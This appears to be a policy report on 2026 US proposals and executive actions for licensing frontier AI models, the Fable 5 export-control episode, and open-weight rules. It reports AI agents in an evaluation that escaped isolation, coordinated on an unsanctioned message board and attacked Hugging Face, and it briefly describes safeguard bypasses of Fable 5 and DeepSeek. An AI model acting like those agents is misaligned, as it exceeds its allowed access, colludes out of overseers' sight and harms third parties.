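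The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have had a year to design an evaluation. Developers would have run the evaluation themselves, sent the office the results and notified it in writing that they wanted to deploy the model.

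The under secretary heading the office could then choose whether to open a review. A review could last up to 90 days, and the company would hear the result within another five. The under secretary could prohibit deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, and would have to explain why.

The company could ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would have 90 days to decide. If it used every step in turn, the process could take about 280 days, not counting the time to prepare new material. The appeal would go to the under secretary's boss, which is a modest safeguard.

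The bill banned deployment only of models that the under secretary had already prohibited, so it did not expressly stop the company from releasing the model the day after it gave notice, while the review was still under way. The bill allowed but did not require the secretary of commerce to close this gap with rules on timing. The gap is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because a later prohibition can't recall weights that have already been released.

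"Deploy" meant providing access outside the developer's custody, so internal use needed no review. The office could require tests only for the listed weapons and cyber risks, which would have excluded most tests for loss of control.

Under this standard, officials would have compared a model with a "baseline risk," which the bill defined as what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. That person might still have a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, so the baseline would rise as those smaller models became more dangerous. A new model could then pass if it added little to a danger that was already serious.

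The bill stated that new requirements should not keep out new entrants, but its definition of a developer included anyone who fine-tuned a covered model. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting one would have had to run the government's evaluation before offering its version to customers. It would also have had to meet the same cybersecurity standards as the company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the original.

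Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The prison term would probably have mattered more to a leading company, since a year of maximum fines comes to $365 million, about the price of one large training run. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, also covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its main purpose is to give Congress evidence for later decisions. The Department of Energy would run a testing program that would include adversarial tests and, in some cases, classified ones, according to ObjectSecurity, a security software company. The tests would cover loss of control as well as weaponization.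 Developers could not deploy a covered system without meeting the program's obligations, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

Those obligations are to take part in the program and supply what the department requests. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so it amounts to compulsory testing with a ban on companies that refuse. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill also directs the program to develop options, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise.

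### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. A news release from his office, carried by Targeted News Service, described it as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development." The bill would create a full licensing regime, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

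Independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government approves to assess frontier developers, would do much of the checking. In September, Schiff had already called a related idea, independent monitors inside AI companies, one of the most promising suggestions, and he wanted the law to require them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff, 2026).

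Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19 and a discussion draft in early December. The outline included safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

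Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The draft would also go further than the MONITOR Act by letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow or the inputs it uses to develop them. CAISI could, for instance, let a company double the compute in its largest training run only once a year. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. California's SB 27 addresses the same danger by capping research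 compute, while the federal draft lets the regulator choose the limit.

Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE as the strongest of the bills before Congress, although only MONITOR has a full license. Their rating seems right because an approval that applies only at release would let a company use a dangerous model internally for months, whereas SAFE's evaluators would see the model before internal use began.

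The SAFE draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall almost fivefold in those 18 months.

It is hard to tell how many companies either bill would cover. Jacobs's announcement refers to "frontier models" and Hashim and colleagues to "advanced AI models," but neither gives a threshold in FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would include well-funded start-ups that a threshold of 10^26 would exempt.

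Both measures would leave stronger state laws in force. So would Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would let the government block models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before January 3, 2027, so Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The sponsors of SAFE have not yet introduced it. Democrats will control Congress from January, which helps all three bills, but Maloy is the only Republican who supports any of them.

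| Proposal | When the control applies | Who tests | Could the developer proceed if officials did nothing? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model law | Before training and before release | Developer, under the agency's supervision | No, for high-concern systems | Never introduced |
| 2024 Preserving American Dominance bill | Before release | Developer, with a government-designed test | Yes, after testing and notice | Lapsed January 2025 |
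| Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Before release | Department of Energy program | Yes, if it had met the program's obligations | In the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | During an emergency | No testing role | Yes | Introduced in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verification organizations | No | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators | Probably, once it had passed the tests | Discussion draft |

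### The case for approval in advance

The economic argument for licensing rests on the fact that a company can't lose more than it has. If releasing a model would bring its developer $5 billion but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the public $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is at most $500 million, so releasing the model still looks very profitable. Liability rules like those in the SAFE draft would make the company pay for ordinary accidents, but they can't make it pay the full cost of a disaster that exceeds its assets.

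Some harms are also permanent. Allowing an activity and punishing the people who do it badly is often sensible when mistakes can be reversed, but it works poorly for a harm like an engineered epidemic, which a court can't end by awarding money to the victims.

The usual precedents for licensing are aviation and medicine, where companies need approval in advance but still innovate. Maloy compares licensing to ordinary diligence, saying that AI companies should be able to show they have "done their homework."

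Licensing AI models is less like licensing drugs or aircraft than it seems. Drug regulators can ask for a trial that compares recovery rates between patients who get the drug and patients who don't, and aircraft engineers know a great deal about how metal fails. Nobody yet has an equally good way to predict what a frontier model will do in millions of conversations or over weeks of unsupervised work.

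A license can also fail when the regulator depends on the company's expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. The agency approved the aircraft in 2017, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI regulators would face at least as much pressure to delegate, because the people who best understand a new model usually work for its developer.

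Events in 2026 have added political force to the case. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents. They accused companies of not being fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for binding government standards and for independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. They did not ask for licensing, and a government could enforce such standards without it by fining companies that break them.

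### Could a government enforce it?

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued that licensing would be unenforceable because training was getting so cheap. Its main example was Falcon, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the newsletter's range of cloud prices, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, training would cost between about $800,000 and $2.3 million, so its estimate of under $1 million assumes prices near the bottom of the range.

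Even at the higher figure, thousands of organizations could have afforded it. But no current American bill would require a license for a model like Falcon. Its chips could have done about 6 × 10^23 operations running at full speed for the whole 60 days, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. The newsletter said a high threshold might be more feasible but would still need either voluntary compliance from every capable developer or "extraordinary powers" for governments.

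The objection has proved weak for large American companies. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $320 million, so few companies can afford one, and chip purchases and cloud bills would reveal which companies carry one out.

The 2024 bill shows roughly what such monitoring would involve. Data center owners would have had to report the location of any facility capable of 10^20 operations per second. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to identify their foreign customers and report suspicious transactions. These are ordinary commercial records, much less intrusive than the "draconian" surveillance the newsletter warned of.

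The data center threshold would have left a gap, though. At 10^15 operations per second for each chip, a site would need 100,000 chips before its owner had to report it, but about 37,000 chips can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. The owner of that smaller site might still have had to report it, depending on how the government counted operations on low-precision numbers, which the same chips can do several times faster.

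Without an international agreement, an American license would bind only American companies. Like an American scraping limit, it would do little to stop foreign developers, such as a Chinese laboratory, from training a model and publishing its weights. Controls on chips might, at best, delay them.

Falling costs limit how long even a well-enforced license could contain a capability. If the compute needed to train a given capability halved every eight months, one that costs $320 million today would cost $1 million in about five and a half years, even if chips got no cheaper. If it halved every four months, that would take less than three years. The newsletter's estimate that licensing would gain "a few years" at most therefore looks about right.

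A delay of a few years could still be useful. Software companies could use the time to find and fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit, and governments could stockpile vaccines or tighten the screening of synthetic DNA. If nobody does this work, the license will only have postponed the danger.

### Who would judge, and by what standard?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in a law review essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They argue that proposals for regulating AI are often poorly matched to the harm they are meant to address, and that some of the proposals' goals conflict. They also doubt that regulators have the technical methods and institutions the proposals assume. This criticism applies especially to licensing, because an official must approve or refuse a license on uncertain evidence.

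Evaluators have made progress since 2024, but the criticism is still strong. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It found that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods that "do not yet exist." The 2024 bill gave a new office one year to invent such an evaluation. If the evaluation had been poor, companies would have trained their staff to pass it, and the public would have taken a pass as proof of safety.

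Regulators could avoid some of the difficulty by basing licenses on a company's precautions instead of predicted outcomes. An inspector can check whether the company encrypts its weights, limits what a new model can access and keeps logs of the model's actions. These precautions would make it more likely that someone notices trouble early, though they would not prove that the model is safe. A refused applicant would also know what to fix.

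Staffing may be the more immediate obstacle. The government division that assesses new AI systems is "tiny," has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) identifies it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and reports that its staff have begun answering informally to a White House office. This raises a concern about licensing, because a president could use approvals to reward friendly companies and delay critical ones.

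The SAFE draft would require many more evaluators than this body has, and they would need enough skill to challenge some of the best-paid engineers in the country. The 2024 bill authorized $50 million for its office, less than a sixth of the cost of a single 10^26 run, and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. Evaluators who work inside a company could also come to identify with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, guards against this by moving them to another site every few years.

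### Models that cause harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The internal OpenAI model that gained limited internet access in September was also not yet a product.

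These incidents weaken the claim that licensing addresses an imaginary danger, but they also count against licenses that apply only at release. The MONITOR Act's approval and the 2024 bill's review would both have come too late to prevent them. SAFE's tests come earlier, before internal deployment, but they might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents carried it out during a test.

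A licensing law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities should therefore also set rules for how companies run them. It might require a company to cut the test network off from the internet, have someone outside the team try to break out of it, and keep a person on duty who can stop every agent at once. These rules would have to apply from the start of training or soon after. They would cost little for a company already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

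Longer reviews also create a safety risk, because defenders lose access to the model along with everyone else. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, a 90-day review takes up half of that time. A hospital, for example, could not use the model to find security holes in its own software until the review ended. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting vetted security teams use a model while its application is pending, but they would have to decide who counts as vetted.

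AI as Normal Technology also warned that licensing could make AI itself less secure. If only a few companies can offer a strong model, thousands of apps will depend on the same one, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. The newsletter noted that many apps already shared GPT-3.5 in 2023, so this problem can arise without licensing. Licensing would make it worse if it reduced the number of suppliers. A license required only above 10^26 training operations would leave app makers free to switch to smaller models, though those might not be good enough for the hardest tasks.

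## Government approval of model releases in the United States in 2026

Congress had not passed a licensing bill by the summer of 2026, but two of the leading American developers spent part of June and July waiting for federal approval to release their newest models to the public.

### From Mythos to the June executive order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. The company judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release and gave access to only a handful of organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The model alarmed the intelligence community, and NOTUS reports that the Trump administration changed its tone on AI safety as a result.

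President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI in front of technology executives on May 21 but canceled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Newsday. The version he signed on June 2 cut the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

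The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) uses a capability threshold instead of a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model." The developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that knew a great deal about pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

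The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer is weaker than it seems because it covers only that section, and the order elsewhere leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

### Eighteen days without Fable

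On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive work.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

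The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown deprived attackers of very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government did not publish its reasoning.

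The administration described the block as temporary from the start. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible," according to InfoQ (2026).

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff. Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos returned only for American organizations that the government had approved. Although no license requirement remained, Anthropic kept coordinating with officials about who else could have access to Mythos.

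According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* reports that Lutnick also said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests.

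### OpenAI waits for clearance

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. Instead, at what it said was the government's request, it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman told his staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer," according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In public he called the limited launch "bad news." The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

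Anthropic was legally bound by a formal order backed by penalties, while OpenAI appears to have received only a request. OpenAI still waited, having received the request two weeks after the government shut down its main rival's best models.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House went through the framework with leading companies, which accepted it. The White House decided not to publish the framework.

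Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. A mixed group of administration officials conducts the review, so no single agency is responsible for the outcome.

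The limit on employees' access is a strength, because a model can do harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and by then companies may have been using them internally for months.

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement in September, while the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding," which means nobody can enforce it in court.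 Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start."

How the government has handled releases since the summer is less clear. On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Hashim and colleagues, writing about the MONITOR Act in December, still treated approval before release as the administration's practice. But as long as the framework stays secret, people outside the government and the companies can't tell which models were reviewed or what officials asked for in return.

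### What export controls can reach

Under American export law, software and technical information can need a license, just as physical goods can, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. The Commerce Department can also tell a company by private letter that particular transactions need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

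The law firm Mayer Brown analyzes the letter's legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026). The department relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mythos's hacking abilities give that worry some factual basis, but the firm finds several weak points:

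- The export statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the position that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying code or technology. Fable's users never receive its weights.
- Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access. Such a bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.
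- The military intelligence rule names particular countries, and nobody had used it before to require licenses for the whole world.

Even on the department's broad reading, export controls would not stop a company from training a model, letting its American staff use it or selling it to Americans. American customers lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones. A company that had checked its customers' citizenship in advance could have kept its domestic service running. Export rules also generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely download, so they do little to stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it.

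Other laws give the president further options. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while President Biden's AI order was in force, considers the Defense Production Act among the most promising. Biden used this Korean War statute to make developers report on their models. In theory, a president could also use it to direct scarce chips to companies that met the government's conditions, though no president has used it so aggressively. The act also protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The memo suggested that such cooperation could produce a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime" without new legislation, which is close to what happened in 2026 by another route. But it concluded that existing powers could not support a full licensing system. The act was due to expire in September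 2025, so using it now depends on Congress having renewed it.

### Whether a court can review the decision

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from that kind of review. A challenger therefore has to make the harder argument that the department went beyond its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

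Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, arguing that the letter exceeded the export statute and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The doubts Mayer Brown raised could therefore stay unresolved until the department sends another such letter.

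A separate case shows that courts can review decisions the government justifies on national security grounds. In late February and early March, the administration labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, during a dispute over military uses of its models. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that these actions violated the company's constitutional rights. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She described the government's record as "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

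That ruling came almost six months after the government acted. A company whose model will be at the frontier for about that long gains little from winning so late, so it has a strong reason to negotiate instead.

### Licensing in all but name

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. In the center's view, officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The center also sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes their cooperation voluntary "in name only." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets and usually disagrees with the center about regulation, told Nolan (2026)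 that he also sees a "de facto licensing regime" (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

The center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to one president holding this power in secret. It gives the hypothetical example of officials granting the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats.

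The administration says it works with companies instead of regulating them. The June order disclaims licensing, the framework is voluntary, and the vice president praised this approach on the day of the accord, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On this view, the export controls were a short emergency measure against a specific danger. Lutnick's description fits that view less well, because he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

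The center's argument is the stronger one for June and July, when both companies waited for officials' approval. It is weaker for the months since, because a developer might now submit a model, hear no objection and release it on schedule. The center also can't prove that fear explains OpenAI's decision. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step toward a wider release, and it may have shared some of the government's worries about cyberattacks.

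### Speed, discretion and who paid

The government acted much faster than most critics of licensing would have predicted. It shut down a model three days after launch, restored it within three weeks and cleared GPT-5.6 in twelve days. Under the 2024 Senate bill, a contested review could have taken about 280 days. But officials dealt with only two companies, both in constant contact with the White House, and they may not be able to keep up that pace with a dozen applicants.

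Officials acted quickly partly because they skipped the steps that protect an applicant. They gave Anthropic no detailed reasons, no hearing and no published standard to meet. The company argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards, frontier developers could release almost nothing, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every attack on its safeguards. Officials did not explain why they acted on this flaw and not on similar ones in other companies' models. Some observers suspected that the administration had singled Anthropic out because of their existing dispute, but the secrecy of the process makes it impossible to confirm or dismiss this.

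Leading companies bore the direct burden. An 18-day shutdown takes away about a tenth of the six months that a model might spend at the frontier. Newcomers faced no review, and companies with less advanced systems will probably also fall outside the August framework, which is roughly what defenders of a high threshold promise.

Smaller companies complained instead about unequal access to information. Three leading laboratories commented on the draft, while companies that the White House didn't invite could not find out what it contained, so a start-up approaching the frontier can't prepare for the test. Nolan reports that some open-source developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, though others think that escaping review will help companies catch up. Neither effect has shown up in market data so far.

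### What a statute could fix

Congress could remove the secrecy and much of the arbitrariness by requiring the government to publish its criteria, apply them to every company above the same threshold, give written reasons and decide by a deadline. It could also give officials direct authority over releases, so that they would not have to stretch export law and a shutdown would not depend on customers' nationality. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Center for American Progress proposes letting the government restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

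A time limit on emergency orders would keep most of their speed. An order could take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the government showed a judge its evidence, in a closed hearing if necessary. Federal courts' temporary restraining orders already work on a similar schedule. Under the 14-day limit, officials would have had to defend the Fable shutdown by June 26.

Legislation would do less to resolve the technical disagreement at the center of the episode. Developers and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale that would score each flaw on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. Officials using that scale might not have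 acted against Fable, but companies wrote the first draft, and a regulator would need its own experts to check the scores.

A statute would not end informal pressure either. A company that sells to the government, needs its permission for other things and has watched a rival lose its best model for 18 days will take an informal request seriously whatever the law requires. Congress could at least require officials to publish every such request within a few weeks, so that others could see which companies received one.

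## What these rules would mean for open-weight models

The Commerce Department was able to cut off Claude Fable 5 with a letter in June 2026 because every copy ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. The same letter would have done almost nothing to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A condition that a paid service can easily meet may therefore amount to a ban on an open release.

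### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that sells access to a model can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening what users type, closing abusive accounts and fixing weaknesses found after release. Once the weights are public, it can rely only on the refusals, which cheap fine-tuning can remove.

Users may not even need to retrain the model to get past its refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested recent open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

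Mistakes also last longer in open-weight models. Suppose a developer learns two months after release that its model can answer more virology questions than the tests suggested. If the model is closed, the developer can block those answers the same day. If the weights are public, it can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

### Approval before publication

The developer of an open-weight model can't meet license conditions such as vetting its biology customers. Officials would therefore have to judge the model as if its safeguards were already gone, by testing it after fine-tuning meant to remove them.

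That standard is sensible, but under it a licensing rule like the one in the MONITOR Act would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model that is safe only because of its safeguards. A model that is harmless without them would get its license after some delay.

AI Frontiers warns that exemptions for small or cheap models create a "regulatory cliff." These exemptions protect open developers only until a model crosses the threshold. California's SB 53 is easier for open developers to comply with because they can supply the documents and incident reports it requires, though they will hear about fewer incidents than a company that keeps logs.

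### Liability for versions that other people have changed

Suppose an American laboratory publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals and reposts it, and a criminal uses that copy to lock a hospital's records. The hospital may never identify the stranger or the criminal, and neither is likely to have much money, so its lawyers will consider suing the laboratory.

The SAFE AI Act draft's liability rule could make the developer of an open model liable for what altered copies do. The rule covers a model's unintended actions, so it seems aimed at AI agents acting on their own. It might not cover a criminal's deliberate attack, but it might cover the actions of an agent that someone had altered carelessly, unless the law transferred responsibility to the person who made the changes. The announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs and her cosponsors does not mention modified versions. They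 were still asking for comments on the text in November, so they have time to settle this.

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from their models and from modified copies, unless whoever modified the model had spent enough on fine-tuning to become responsible for it. Critics in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill gave no concrete guidance on which guardrails would be enough, and that developers would keep their models closed to avoid the risk.

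The critics were right about the missing guidance, but reasonable care is a weaker duty than a guarantee, and a developer that had tested its model thoroughly would have had a defense. Under a clearer rule, courts would judge the original developer on what it knew and tested before publication, including the effects of cheap fine-tuning, and judge later modifiers on what they changed. Protecting open developers this way has a real drawback, because the hospital would sometimes recover no damages.

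### Duties to withdraw or shut down a model

If the AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown duty covered every copy of a model, a developer could comply only by never publishing the weights. The final version of SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled. This made the duty workable for open developers but much less useful in an emergency.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer of open weights could take down its download page and ask hosting sites to remove their copies. That would make the model harder for ordinary businesses to find but would not affect copies on private machines.

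Some duties conflict with open-source licenses. A draft of California's Senate Bill 1000 requires a developer to end a licensee's authorization within 72 hours of learning that the licensee has modified a generative AI system so that it no longer complies with the law. The blog The Build points out that the Apache and MIT licenses, two of the most common, are irrevocable, although it finds the clause less alarming than its reputation suggests. The duty applies only to licensees the developer can identify, and most people who download a model are anonymous.

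### Where the EU's open-source exemption stops

Under Article 53(2) of the AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a license is not "free and open-source" if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission.

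The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the EU's exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of an open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. Those duties continue throughout the model's life, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), and the official documentation forms include questions about fine-tuned versions.

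Public projects are already close to the threshold. Apertus, a fully open model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer in 2025, has 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A successor that used twice as much compute would lose the exemption.

The final code requires companies that sign it to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. They don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, because stealing it would give a thief nothing new.

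### The dispute in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

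Nvidia responded by organizing a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which more than 200 companies and organizations signed. OpenAI and Google joined only after people noticed their absence, and Anthropic did not sign, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) observes that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never published a model's weights.

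The signers admit that developers can't control weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that open models still make AI safer, because many people can examine them, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also want defenders to have models as capable as the ones attackers use.

Some of these benefits are easy to confirm. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires access to the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper, for criminals as well as legitimate users. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12.

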